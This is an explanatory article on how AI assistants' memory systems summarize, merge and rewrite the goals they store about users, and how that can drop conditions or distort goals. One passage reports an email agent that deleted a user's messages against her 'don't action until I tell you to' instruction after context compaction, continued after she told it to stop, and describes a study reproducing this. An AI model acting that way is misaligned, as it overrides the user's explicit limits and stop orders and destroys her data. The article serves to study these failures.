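# When AI assistants rewrite the goals they store about users

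## How assistants keep written goals about their users

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini can carry information about a person from one conversation into the next, a feature the companies call memory. The information is stored as short notes or a few paragraphs of text about the user's work, family, tastes and plans. Some of it describes what the user wants to achieve, such as paying off a debt, finishing a novel or changing careers. A *stored goal* is a written statement of such an aim that the assistant keeps across conversations, perhaps for years.

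Assistants summarize the goals they store, merge them with other notes and edit them, often in the background while the user is doing something else. Any such change to the text is a *rewrite*, which is compared with the *original wording*, the user's own sentences as first typed or said. Rewrites may be harmless tidying, or they may slowly turn one goal into another. Hardly anyone has measured how rewrites affect personal goals, and most of the relevant evidence comes from the notes AI agents keep about tasks, essays that models revise, and people's survey answers.

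An invented example helps. Suppose a user types this to an assistant:

> Open my own bakery by spring 2028. I accept two years of lower income. Don't let me talk myself out of it after a bad week.

The goal has four parts. The first is the target, which is the user's own bakery, so a job in somebody else's would not count. The second is the deadline, spring 2028. The third is the accepted cost, two years of lower income. The user has already weighed this, so an assistant that later raises the pay cut as a reason to hesitate adds nothing. The fourth is the instruction about bad weeks, which tells the assistant how to treat things the user will say later.

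### Notes outside the model

The language model that generates an assistant's replies does not change while someone chats with it, and its parameters (the numbers that training sets) are the same for everyone. Anything specific to one person therefore has to be in the model's context, the text that the surrounding software gives the model as input before it replies. The context holds the current conversation, the company's instructions and, if memory is on, notes about the user, which the software keeps in ordinary storage outside the model. Garimella, in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, points out that the saved notes are in the system's own words and are far shorter than the chats they come from.

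The model acts on the text of the note and has no other access to what the user meant at the time. If the note is only "User is interested in baking", the model can't take the user's 2028 deadline into account.

ChatGPT can partly make up for this by drawing on old chats, where the original wording may turn up. But according to OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, it does so only when extra context is likely to improve a response. The old chat may also be gone. In both ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, deleting a conversation does not necessarily delete a saved memory that came from it, so someone who clears out old chats can be left with only the assistant's version of a goal.

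The wording of a stored goal matters more as assistants do more on their own. In September 2026 OpenAI began rolling out "dots", which its *ChatGPT release notes* describe as always-on agents that take a goal from the user and keep working on it between conversations. A user can object immediately to a strange answer in a chat, but an agent working overnight has only the stored text to go on. Users do set limits on what a dot may do alone, and they can review its results.

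### Custom instructions, saved memories and consolidated memory

ChatGPT has the longest public record of changes to its memory, and it has three quite different ways of keeping text about a user.

Custom instructions are the simplest way to store a user's goals. The user writes them to tell ChatGPT what it should know and how it should respond. If the would-be bakery owner pasted those three sentences into the custom instructions, ChatGPT would store the original wording, including the part about bad weeks.

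ChatGPT's saved memories are separate entries in a list. OpenAI began testing them in February 2024 and dates their launch to April of that year. According to *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT stores, updates or deletes entries by calling a tool named "bio" during a conversation. The model writes the entry, typically a line like "User is learning Python", and passes it to the tool. So the model usually chooses the words, even when a user asks it to save something.

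OpenAI later criticized that design in *Dreaming*, the June 2026 announcement of its replacement, which compares the old system to someone who took a few notes and forgot everything else. ChatGPT wrote entries only during a conversation, and the entries became outdated. For example, a note that a user is travelling to Singapore in July would be wrong by August.

In *consolidation*, a model condenses many notes or conversations into fewer notes, usually in the background. OpenAI introduced its first version in April 2025 under the name "dreaming", which goes through the chat history and curates memories without any request from the user. It ran alongside the saved list for a year because OpenAI did not consider it good enough to work alone. The June 2026 system builds on dreaming and no longer needs the saved list. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*,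 ChatGPT now keeps a prose profile under headings such as work, hobbies and travel instead of the bullet list. Users can view a *memory summary*, which may omit things ChatGPT remembers, and can switch back to the old list where that option is available.

A goal stored as an entry in a list stays as it is until the model or the user changes or deletes it. In the newer system, which keeps a profile instead, revision is routine. OpenAI describes it as continually updating a broader summary, and warns that information from past chats can change as ChatGPT updates what is "most useful to remember". The wording of the bakery goal can therefore change without any error, because the goal is part of a text that a model keeps revising.

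OpenAI's example is again the Singapore trip. Before the trip, the memory reads "You're going to Singapore in July". Afterwards, the system changes it to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" without the user saying anything, and dinner suggestions return to the user's home town. This is a good rewrite, but it is about the easiest possible case because the date provides nearly all the evidence.

OpenAI evaluates ChatGPT's memory against three aims. The first is carrying useful context forward, which is tested by whether the model correctly uses a relevant fact about the user. The second is following preferences and constraints, such as giving a vegetarian only vegetarian meal ideas. The third is staying current, which is tested with prompts whose correct answer depends on how much time has passed. According to The Decoder, the score for factual recall rose from 41.5% in 2024 to 67.9% in 2025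 and 82.8% with the new system. The reported score for staying current rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1% with the new system. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* gives the same 2025 and 2026 figures and attributes them to OpenAI's internal evaluations.

None of the three aims covers whether a goal keeps its wording. A system could do well on recall by producing "the user wants to open a bakery" whenever that fact is relevant, even if the note no longer includes the deadline or the trade-off the user accepted. The preference test comes closest to catching a loss, because OpenAI counts instructions about how ChatGPT should respond as preferences, and the sentence about bad weeks is one. But the test would have to include such an instruction, and it would detect the loss only through a poor reply later. No score compares the stored text with what the user first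 said. That omission is reasonable if the concern is restaurant recommendations in the wrong city, but more serious if the memory holds someone's plans for the next two years.

Claude saves memory as a set of topics during the conversation, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. An older design, which condensed the whole chat history into one synthesis every 24 hours, survives only in a small number of business accounts. Each topic is a short file that users can open and edit, according to Anthropic's launch post, *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, so a goal can have its own file instead of a clause in a profile. Claude still updates the files itself. Gemini keeps the user's own statements separate from what it gathers. Users can type in things for it to remember or ask it to save something mid-chat, according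 to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*. A separate setting lets it use details from past chats, and Google turned that setting on by default when it brought the feature to the UK in 2026, according to its *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*.

### Who writes the notes

OpenAI has often presented saved memories as the user's choice. One of its help pages, *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, defines them as details "you have explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember". OpenAI's initial description, in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), was more accurate. It told users that they could ask ChatGPT to remember something or let it pick up details itself. In practice, ChatGPT saves the great majority of memories without being asked.

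The evidence comes from ChatGPT data that users exported and donated to researchers. Garimella collected 12,112 memories from 766 users and had another model, GPT-5, label each one. Only 0.6% showed any sign that the user had asked for the memory. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, looked at 7,051 memory updates and concluded that 4.64% resulted from a direct command. They searched the user's message just before each update for phrases such as "remember this" in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, allowing for some typos.

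Neither percentage deserves much trust to the decimal point. Garimella calls the work a first pass, and a finished memory entry will often carry no trace of the request behind it, so 0.6% may well be too low. Keyword matching errs in both directions: it misses a request in unusual words, and it can count a message that contains "note that" for some unrelated reason. The two audits are not independent either. Zaman and Hoque also report 766 users with memories, and their data seem to come from the same donors, in India, Brazil, Nigeria and Pakistan. (Their smaller total probably reflects the fact that they grouped entries by conversation.)

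Dash and colleagues got nearly the same answer from different people, which makes the overall picture convincing. They studied 2,050 memories from a pool of 80 participants, mostly in the United States and Europe, and found that users had initiated 84 of them, or 4%. By each method, the model initiated at least 95% of the memories.

The audits are limited evidence about goals. They cover memories of every sort, most of them mundane, though some record desires and plans. They measure who initiated each memory, not whether it was accurate or whether the user would have minded. They also cover the older list of saved memories. In the consolidated system, the background process writes memories by design, so there is less to count. Counting has also become harder because, as far as Zaman and Hoque could tell, ChatGPT's data export no longer includes the memory entries.

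### A changed mind and a changed record

People often revise their goals, by choice or because circumstances change, and an assistant's memory should reflect those revisions. Suppose the bakery user writes in the summer of 2027 that a lease has fallen through and the opening will have to wait until autumn 2028. The assistant should replace the stored deadline. Anthropic advertises Claude's memory with a similar example, in which a user mentions that a project deadline has moved and the next conversation starts from the new date.

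Suppose the user says nothing about the deadline for eight months, and a background pass tidies the profile and drops the bakery's date. Nobody decided to remove the deadline, but the new text may look just as it would if someone had, and an assistant with only the note in its context cannot tell the difference.

Time alone can justify some edits, as with the Singapore trip, but it justifies less for a goal than for a trip. Someone who had a ticket for July has very probably gone and come back by August. After spring 2028, though, the user may have opened the bakery, delayed it or changed plans, and the date itself doesn't favour any of these. "You opened a bakery in spring 2028" would be a guess, and so would any wording that treats the plan as over. If the user hasn't mentioned the bakery for eight months, that is even weaker evidence, because people saving for an oven don't necessarily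 talk about it.

The bad week is a harder case. One evening the user types that the whole bakery idea is probably stupid. The user had asked in advance for doubts like this not to count, but an assistant that always follows the newest statement would record a change of mind. The request can't hold forever, since people do sometimes give up a plan for good reasons during a bad week, and the user didn't specify how many such evenings amount to a decision. The assistant can weigh this question only if the sentence about bad weeks is still in the note. If an earlier rewrite dropped it, the model could reasonably write "User now has doubts about opening a bakery."

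## What summarizing, merging and editing do to a goal

The software could replace the stored goal with a line such as "User now has doubts about opening a bakery", save that line as a second note, or not save it at all. The outcome depends on the update procedure, the steps the software follows to turn a conversation into a change in its notes.

### One update, step by step

Mem0, which makes memory software for AI agents, published the procedure it used until 2026 (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, *Mem0*, 2025). The procedure has an extraction phase and an update phase. In the bakery example, the user's message about the lost lease postpones the opening to autumn 2028.

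In the extraction phase, a language model receives that message, the assistant's reply, the ten messages before them and a running summary of the whole conversation. It then lists the facts worth keeping, which might produce one candidate note, "User's bakery opening has moved to autumn 2028."

In the update phase, the software looks for the ten stored notes closest in meaning to the candidate. It compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from texts so that similar texts get similar numbers. The model then sees the candidate next to those ten notes and picks one of four operations:

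- ADD stores the candidate as a new note, if no equivalent note exists.
- UPDATE changes an existing note that the candidate adds something to.
- DELETE removes an existing note that the candidate contradicts.
- NOOP ("no operation") leaves everything alone.

The pseudocode in the paper's appendix shows how a goal could lose information. The main text describes UPDATE as adding to a note, but the pseudocode overwrites the old text with the candidate whenever the candidate contains more information. The two years of lower income would then be kept only if the model had copied them into the candidate. DELETE is worse. A new deadline contradicts the old one, and the pseudocode removes a contradicted note without storing the candidate. Software that followed this exactly would leave someone who postponed a bakery by six months with no bakery goal at all. The working software may well be less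 crude, since a model picks the operation and can choose UPDATE instead.

Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a survey of such systems, gives the general form:

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$$

The memory M at step t+1 is a function U of the old memory, the new input x (such as a user's message), the agent's action a, the feedback o from its surroundings and any reward-like signal r. Du stresses that U summarizes, removes duplicates, settles contradictions and deletes, as well as appending. Because later memories build on earlier ones, one bad write can affect many later steps.

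U does not take the user's original wording as an input, so after the first write, the user's own sentences affect the result only if the old memory still contains them. The assistant's own action is an input, so the assistant's suggestions can end up in the notes about the user. Du's companion formula for choosing an action takes the agent's active goals as an input separate from memory. In a personal assistant, however, the user's long-term goal is usually part of the memory, so U processes it like any other note.

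### Seven ways to change the bakery goal

The table shows what a rewrite can do to the goal. All the lines are invented.

| Rewrite | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Drop a part | User wants to open their own bakery by spring 2028 and accepts two years of lower income. | User wants to open their own bakery by spring 2028. |
| Generalize | User wants to open their own bakery. | User wants to work in the food business. |
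| Weaken | User will open a bakery by spring 2028. | User hopes to open a bakery around 2028. |
| Strengthen | User accepts two years of lower income. | User accepts a lower income for as long as the bakery needs it. |
| Merge with another goal | User wants to open a bakery by spring 2028. User wants to pay off a car loan. | User wants to open a bakery after paying off a car loan. |
| Treat a passing remark as a revision | User wants to open their own bakery. (The user then remarks that a job at the supermarket bakery sounds restful.) | User would now prefer a job at a supermarket bakery. |
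| Present an inference as the user's statement | No note. (The user asks what a market stall costs.) | User said they want to start with a market stall. |

*Softening* is any rewrite that makes a goal less demanding, less definite or less urgent. The third row is the clearest example, but dropping a deadline or generalizing the target can also soften a goal. Strengthening a goal does harm too, since an agent working from the fourth row's new text might recommend a loan that takes five years of low income to repay. The merged note makes the bakery wait for the car loan, an order the user never gave, even though the merge looks like routine tidying.

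Most of these rewrites are correct when they record a decision the user stated, such as the move to autumn 2028 or a real choice to pay off the car first. The assistant can also fix spelling or merge two notes about the same bakery without asking. It should make a *material change* only when the user has decided on it. A change is material if it would alter what the assistant does or if the user would not accept the result as the same goal. Leaving out the sentence about bad weeks is material even though the target and the date stay the same, because the assistant will behave differently after the next bad week.

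An inference can also be legitimate if the note labels it as one. "User asked about the cost of a market stall" is accurate, and so is "User may be considering a market stall (inferred)". *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (2026) uses the term "provenance-role collapse" for what happens without the label. When a system keeps its memory as plain text, the model can no longer tell where a piece of information came from or how much authority it has. The paper proposes storing different kinds of memory as different types and tying each claim to its evidence. For a goal, this would mean recording its *provenance*, a link back to the user's words it is based on.

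Omissions are harder to notice than inventions. *MemDoctor* (2026), a paper on memory errors in assistants that handle both images and text, includes a recipe for simulating "update loss", where a merge loses something the old record contained. A model receives a merged record and removes everything that would answer a particular question. It is instructed to make the damaged record read fluently, with no hint that anything is missing. The recipe shows what such losses look like but doesn't measure how often they occur. A user who glanced at "User wants to open their own bakery by spring 2028" would probably accept it, even if a merge had dropped part of the goal.

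### How closely ChatGPT's notes follow what people said

The most direct evidence on real notes comes from Dash and colleagues, who counted who had initiated ChatGPT's memories and compared the memories with the users' own text. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. The participants requested their ChatGPT histories under the GDPR, the European Union law that lets people demand a copy of the data a company holds on them, and donated them to the study. Each had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. The 2,050 memories came from 65 of the 80 participants. The researchers found each memory through the record that the "bio" tool leaves in the history, then traced it back to the message that triggered it.

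GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, sorted the memories into seven kinds of mental state taken from psychology and found at least one kind in 52% of them. Of those, 73% recorded a desire, 16% an intention, 14% an emotion and 11% a belief. So roughly 38% of all the memories recorded something the user wanted. That is an upper limit for goals, because the desire category covers preferences, such as a liking for short answers, and wishes as well as aspirations. Some of the goals are also too vague to help an assistant much. One of the paper's examples is a user's "strong desire to make meaningful changes in his life", though the user may not have been any more specific.

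To test fidelity, GPT-4o rated how well each memory followed from the user's history:

| Rating | Share of memories |
|---|---|
| Directly stated, or paraphrased and summarized | 77% |
| Logically inferred | 14% |
| Weakly supported | 5% |
| Unsupported or contradicted | 4% |

Two authors rated 50 of the memories by hand and agreed with the model judge about 94% of the time. They conclude that most memories represent the conversations faithfully. The judge rated some of ChatGPT's memories too low because it did not see files that users had uploaded.

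A middling rating can involve a change like the following. A participant asked for "cheap meal suggestions" that would give more energy through the day, and the memory recorded that he "wants to improve his energy levels by adjusting his diet". GPT-4o labeled this a logical inference, which is reasonable. But it turns a request for some meals into a standing personal goal, and the part of the memory that the paper quotes leaves out "cheap". An assistant relying on that text might suggest expensive meals.

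The 77% also depends on what the judge compared each memory with. The user's full history included earlier memories written by ChatGPT, so a memory that repeated an earlier mistake could still earn a good rating. When the judge saw only the message that had triggered the memory, the average rating fell from 4.25 to 3.4 out of 5. Much of that drop is not due to repeated mistakes, since a message often makes sense only with the conversation around it.

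A larger gap, for goals, is that all these scores measure whether the user's text supports the note, and none measures how much of what the user said is in it. The bare "User wants to open a bakery" would get the top rating. A second measure in the study, the share of a memory's words that also appear in the user's text, misses omissions too, and a short note made of the user's own words scores very well on it. Catching omissions would require starting from the user's sentences and looking for each part in the note. The researchers also didn't follow single entries from one version to the next, so the study covers how ChatGPT words a memory but not what later rewrites do to it.

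### The email agent and its lost condition

An agent can do harm while pursuing the right goal if it has lost a condition attached to that goal. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, had an agent built with the open-source software OpenClaw go through her email. According to her account, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his weblog, she told it to suggest what to archive or delete, and "don't action until I tell you to". Fortune (2026) reports that this had worked for weeks in a test inbox. In her real inbox, the agent started deleting emails.

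Yue blamed *compaction*. When a long task fills the model's context, the software has a model summarize the work so far, discards the full text and continues from the summary. "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction," she wrote.

The reports are broadly credible, but they all rest on Yue's own posts and screenshots. They differ on how much was deleted. Fortune reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* describes the loss of a huge chunk of it. The cause is also uncertain. Yue had earlier removed the instructions to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, and she wondered whether she had missed one. The screenshots also show the agent continuing after she typed "Stop don't do anything", which the loss of an earlier instruction doesn't explain.

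A controlled experiment makes her explanation plausible. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the same kind of job with the condition "don't act until I tell you to". Once its context was long enough, they compacted it and told the agent to continue, without authorizing any deletion. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction. It deleted emails afterwards in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the condition was missing from the summary.

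The summaries kept the condition in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the condition was lost (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where it survived (8%). Repeating the condition in the first message after compaction cut the sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. Keeping the text matters a great deal, though an agent will sometimes ignore a condition that is in its context.

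The instruction about bad weeks is what Wang and colleagues call a side constraint. Removing it leaves the main goal intact but changes which behaviour is acceptable. The summarizers they tested, mostly fairly small open-weight models, kept an average of 17% of such constraints across chats, tool use and research tasks. Introducing a constraint with "This is an important constraint" made it slightly more likely to survive. Having a second model read only the user's messages and keep a separate list of constraints worked much better, preserving more than 90% of them.

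Stronger models do better, but summaries lose some kinds of instruction far more often than others. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined 44 real sessions in which people worked with a coding agent. Summaries kept 81% of the 269 requirements that users had stated. They lost only 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. In a separate test on programming tasks, the summaries dropped rules even though the prompt asked for constraints that should persist. Salle and colleagues suspect that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue the task, and that it can continue without the constraints, though not correctly.

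These notes cover tasks lasting hours, and nobody has run the same count on personal goals kept for months, but the pattern carries over fairly naturally to the bakery. The user brings up the bakery whenever they ask about ovens, leases or flour, so a summary that left it out would soon get it back. They may have mentioned the two years of lower income only once, so a summary that dropped that detail might never recover it.

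### Scoring the update itself

Most memory tests check only the answer to a question at the end, so they don't show where an error arose. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) scores extraction, updating and question answering separately. Models invented its 20 users, with life stories built around career goals, and wrote long conversations for them. For every change in a user's life, the data set includes the old note and the correct new one, which makes it possible to tell whether a system updated the note correctly, updated it wrongly or missed the change.

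By far the most common failure was missing the update. On the shorter version of the test, Mem0 made 25.5% of the updates correctly and missed 74.0%. The best system, MemOS, made 62.1% correctly and missed 37.5%. No system got more than 1.2% of updates wrong, but Chen and colleagues warn that this is not reassuring, because few updates got far enough to go wrong. Often the system had never stored the old note. *MemReader* (2026) has since reported much better scores on the same test, with 94.55% correct and 5.12% missed.

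Even a perfect HaluMem score would not guarantee that the bakery goal was intact. A typical HaluMem update replaces one state with another, such as an old job title with a new one or "good" health with "poor", and the score depends on whether the new state is in memory. If the bakery user changed the date to autumn 2028, the update would count as a success as long as the new date was stored, even if the sentence about bad weeks had been lost or altered.

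HaluMem does test one other kind of rewrite, in which a system stores the assistant's words as if they were the user's. In some conversations the assistant mentions something false but plausible about the user, who doesn't confirm it, and a good system should not store it. Mem0 ignored 56.8% of these planted claims. MemOS, the best system at updating, ignored the fewest, at 44.9%. The systems that stored the most also tended to store more of the false claims.

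Mem0's newer design, announced in *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026), stores facts that the agent produces, including its recommendations, "with equal weight". This is sensible for "I've booked your flight for March 3", which the older version often ignored. It is riskier for "You could start with a market stall" if the user moves on to another subject without responding.

The opposite error is to keep acting on something the user has withdrawn. Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, built a benchmark called Memora to measure it, with simulated conversations covering up to three months. It is one of the few that include goals, such as budgets and fitness targets, alongside preferences and activities. Each question comes with a list of facts the answer must contain and a list of outdated facts it must not. The score is

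$$\max(0,\; P - \lambda(1 - F))$$

where P is the share of required facts that appear, F is the share of outdated facts that stay out, and λ is the outdated facts' share of all the items on the two lists. Suppose the bakery user has moved the opening to autumn 2028 and asks for a schedule. Three facts are required and one, the spring date, is outdated. An answer with all three facts that still mentions spring has P = 1, F = 0 and λ = 1/4, so it scores 0.75. A test that only checked for the required facts would give it full marks.

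The penalty for outdated facts lowered the memory systems' scores by an average of 18.2 points out of a possible 300 on one week of conversations, and 29.5 points on three months. Uddin and colleagues also read 25 bad recommendations from the system that did best at recommending. Outdated memories caused 16 of them. One user had moved from non-fiction to contemporary fiction, and the system suggested a historical biography. The sample is small, and the example concerns taste rather than a goal, but an assistant that kept steering someone towards opening a bakery after they had dropped the plan would make the same mistake.

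An assistant that rewrites stored goals too readily loses the conditions attached to them, but if it rewrites too little, it acts on old plans. Mem0 stopped rewriting in April 2026, and its software now only adds notes. The company admitted that with the old procedure "overwrites sometimes erased key information from the original fact". When a user moves from New York to San Francisco, the software now keeps both facts and relies on search to rank the current one higher, according to Mem0's *Platform* migration guide. Scores on questions about updated knowledge rose from 79.5 to 93.6 on one benchmark, but Mem0 improved its search at the same time, which may account for some of the gain.

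A system that keeps everything has to resolve contradictions when it uses the stored facts. On a larger benchmark, this was the new system's worst category out of ten, with a score of 35.7 in the version with a million tokens (words or pieces of words) of conversation. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that the model can still answer with an older fact when the search returns the newest one. *AtomMem* (2026) takes a middle course, changing a stored fact only when new information conflicts with it. On every type of question tested, this did better than a broader rule that rewrote a fact whenever new information concerned the same item.

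All of these tests treat the newest statement as the true one. That is right for an address or a job title. But if an assistant kept the bakery goal unchanged after a gloomy evening, as the user had asked, a benchmark built on this rule would count that as a missed update.

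## Why a rewritten goal may come out less ambitious

A rewrite can raise a goal as well as lower it. If both errors were equally common, a user with many stored goals would find some notes too ambitious and others not ambitious enough. Rewriting is biased towards softening if it lowers goals more often than it raises them, or by more. This can happen without any motive, because a writing habit from training can lower a goal in a single background pass, even without repeated rewriting or an incentive to choose easy goals.

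Four habits could have this effect. The table gives an invented result of each for the bakery goal.

| Habit | Possible new note |
|---|---|
| Choosing moderate phrasing | User would like to open a bakery, perhaps around 2028. |
| Adding cautions | User wants to open a bakery by spring 2028 while keeping a financial safety net. |
| Recording what seems feasible | User wants to start selling bread from home. |
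| Treating discouragement as a decision | User is reconsidering the bakery plan. |

The user had accepted two years of lower income. Although the safety net sounds sensible, an assistant working from the new note might advise against the lease the plan requires.

### Moderate phrasing

A language model writes by choosing likely words, and a goal that commits the user to a date and a pay cut is unusual text. The model's paraphrase of such a goal may therefore be more ordinary and milder.

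*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) seems to support this most directly, though it is about essays. In the study, 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness. A randomly chosen 45 wrote without AI, and the other 55 could use GPT-4o-mini however they liked. Roughly half of the 55 used it for information or criticism, or barely at all. The rest, the heavy users, had it generate much of their text. GPT-4o then classified each essay as arguing for, against or neither. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than in the group without AI. Heavy users also found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, though they were about as satisfied with them.

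The assignment was random, but the 68.9% doesn't compare the two assigned groups. Participants chose how much to rely on the model, and someone with no firm view about money and happiness has more reason to let it write the essay. Comparing all 55 with all 45 would have avoided this problem but diluted the effect. Some heavy users may also never have told the model what they thought, in which case the neutral essay is just what it writes without an opinion to work from. Stored goals differ in this respect because they start from something the user said.

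Abdulhai and colleagues' second test is closer to that situation. They took 86 essays for or against self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT, and revised after receiving an expert's comments. They gave the same first drafts and comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with instructions that ranged from a general revision to minimal edits or grammar only, and compared the embeddings of the texts before and after. The students' revisions were small and went in many directions, while the models' revisions were larger and moved the essays in a common direction, even with the instruction to make minimal edits.

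That direction was towards support for self-driving cars, not towards neutrality. One student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready". Claude Haiku, asked only to fix the grammar, dropped "perhaps" and wrote that America is not ready "until we can implement them efficiently". Removing the hedge strengthened the claim, but the addition turned a doubt about the technology into a condition for adopting it. The models also used 37–54% more positive words and 24–38% more negative ones, whereas a model that toned everything down would have used fewer of both.

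In larger studies of opinion writing, AI assistance made people's views seem stronger rather than softer. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs on political questions and then edit an AI version until it reflected their opinion. About 10,000 readers rated both versions without knowing which was which. With AI, the writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident on a 100-point scale. Hesitant writers changed most, with those near the bottom of the confidence range gaining 18.3 points and those near the top only 2.6. Writers also seemed less angry, so the models did soften some things.

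*Stance Drift* (Liu, Bien and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 112 debate propositions. A model wrote a short argument from one of five positions, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly", and a separate call to the same model identified the position from the text. All nine models misread moderate positions as extreme more often than they misread extreme positions as moderate. GPT-5.4 made the first error in 32.8% of all cases and the second in 0.2%.

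These results make a general preference for moderate wording look unlikely. They don't settle the question for goals, because people tend to use strong language when arguing about fuel tax, while a memory note is a short record in the third person. The usual form of such a note, "User wants to...", may make goals sound more alike in strength, since it weakens "I will" and can make a passing wish sound firmer, as when ChatGPT turned a request for cheap meals into a personal aim.

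### Caution learned in training

Developers train assistants on judgments of what makes a good reply, and for big personal decisions those judgments can reward caution. *Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?* (2025), for example, includes a scoring guide that favours open questions and advice offered as an option, and gives "You must quit your job immediately" as a bad example. That standard is fair for replying to a stranger, but it does harm if the model also applies it when recording what the user has already decided.

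How cautious models are depends on the kind of question. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) report in *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making* that models favoured doing nothing in moral dilemmas more than a sample of 285 Americans did. A second study, with 490 people, replicated this. In that study, every model except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no", so rephrasing the question could reverse the decision.

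Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, gave eight models 218 dilemmas, each in two versions. In one dilemma, a friend will put down an injured deer only if asked in the first version, and will do it unless stopped in the second. A model that answers "no" both times has chosen inaction twice, with opposite results for the deer. The models did this in 6.3% to 55% of the dilemmas, and within each family the larger model did it less. The rate averaged 30% on this set, which Lee and colleagues had picked as likely to bring out the bias, and 17% on a random draw from the whole pool. The model least biased toward inaction, Gemini 2.0 Flash, chose action in both versions in 22.7% of cases.

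Leaving a job to open a bakery departs from the default, so a lean towards inaction could matter, but the evidence for that lean comes from moral dilemmas. The evidence on money is different. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) found that models recommend holding more in stocks and saving more than people actually do. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models rated moral and health risks far higher than people do, yet often showed less concern than people about taking risks. Models therefore don't look timid in every area. For the bakery user, the most relevant finding is the advice to save more, because the plan depends on two lean years.

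### The model's idea of what is feasible

A model that has to summarize what someone wants may instead write what that person will probably end up doing. If a user wants to open a bakery, "User wants to start selling bread from home" might be a sensible forecast, but it is a false record of what the user wants.

In conversation, models often make the opposite mistake and encourage a plan that can't work. Ariel and Laban (2026), in *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, wrote 130 requests for advice in which some hard fact, such as an eligibility cutoff, ruled out the obvious answer. They scored whether each reply contained anything useful besides its supportive sentences. Depending on the model, 0% to 37.7% of the replies failed, and stronger models generally did better. So the better models point out obstacles more reliably, which improves their advice but may also give them more reason to make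 a goal less ambitious when they write it down.

A model's estimate of what is feasible also depends on who the user appears to be. Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) ran the largest test of this for careers in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, a preregistered experiment with 80,000 queries. They asked four models for advice on negotiating a job offer for candidates who differed only in first name and pronouns. All four recommended higher salary targets for men, with gaps from $1,594 (Llama 3.3 70B) to $15,915 (Claude Sonnet 4.6). The average gap was $5,820, but Born and colleagues put little weight on it because the models differ so much.

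The models also ranked 25 things a candidate might negotiate for, placing remote work and parental leave higher for women, and stock options and relocation help higher for men. The differences closely followed 500 American adults' ratings of how strongly they associated each item with a caregiver's or a breadwinner's role.

Born and colleagues argue that applying a group average to someone who has revealed no preference is discrimination, even if the average is accurate. On this view, a model shouldn't assume that a woman wants flexible work, even if women do care more about it on average. That seems right, and the argument is stronger for a stored goal, which is supposed to record what one particular person wants.

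The experiment is limited evidence about rewrites because the candidates had stated no preferences, so the models had to guess. A user who has named a target leaves less room for guessing, and such a bias is most likely to affect whatever the user left open, such as how large the bakery should be. Born and colleagues also varied only gender, using jobs in the United States and names that Americans tend to read as white. Their results can't show whether a user's class or nationality has a similar effect.

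### A bad week read as a decision

When the bakery user says the whole idea is probably stupid, they could be expressing a mood or a decision. Either way, the words are the user's own, so a link from the note back to its source would look sound.

A user's passing answer can strongly affect the financial advice a model gives. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) used surveys in which people rated their own willingness to take risks twice. When the ratings were six months apart, with no financial crisis in between, the change in rating alone moved the share of stocks that models recommended by 11.2 to 17.7 percentage points. Some of those people may really have changed their minds, and the surveys can't fully separate that from noise, but the models received only one rating and treated it as settled.

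Gloomy wording can make an assistant's advice more negative even when the facts stay the same. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 decisions about health, money, careers and legal disputes, and stated the same odds either as the chance of a good outcome or as the chance of missing it. Across seven models, switching the wording changed the recommendation in 2,153 of 6,644 cases (32.4%). The answer went from "uncertain" under the hopeful wording to "no" under the gloomy one in 1,301 of those cases, and from "yes" to "uncertain" in 681. Only 42 flipped between "yes" and "no". Someone who describes the bakery after a bad week will probably talk about the chance of failure, and the assistant may become more doubtful without learning anything new about the bakery.

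Temporary worries can also stay in an assistant's memory after their cause has passed. In an example from *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a user worried about an exam for two weeks, then took it, felt it went well and wanted to celebrate. The assistant still had the old worries stored, and its reply mentioned "possibly failing".

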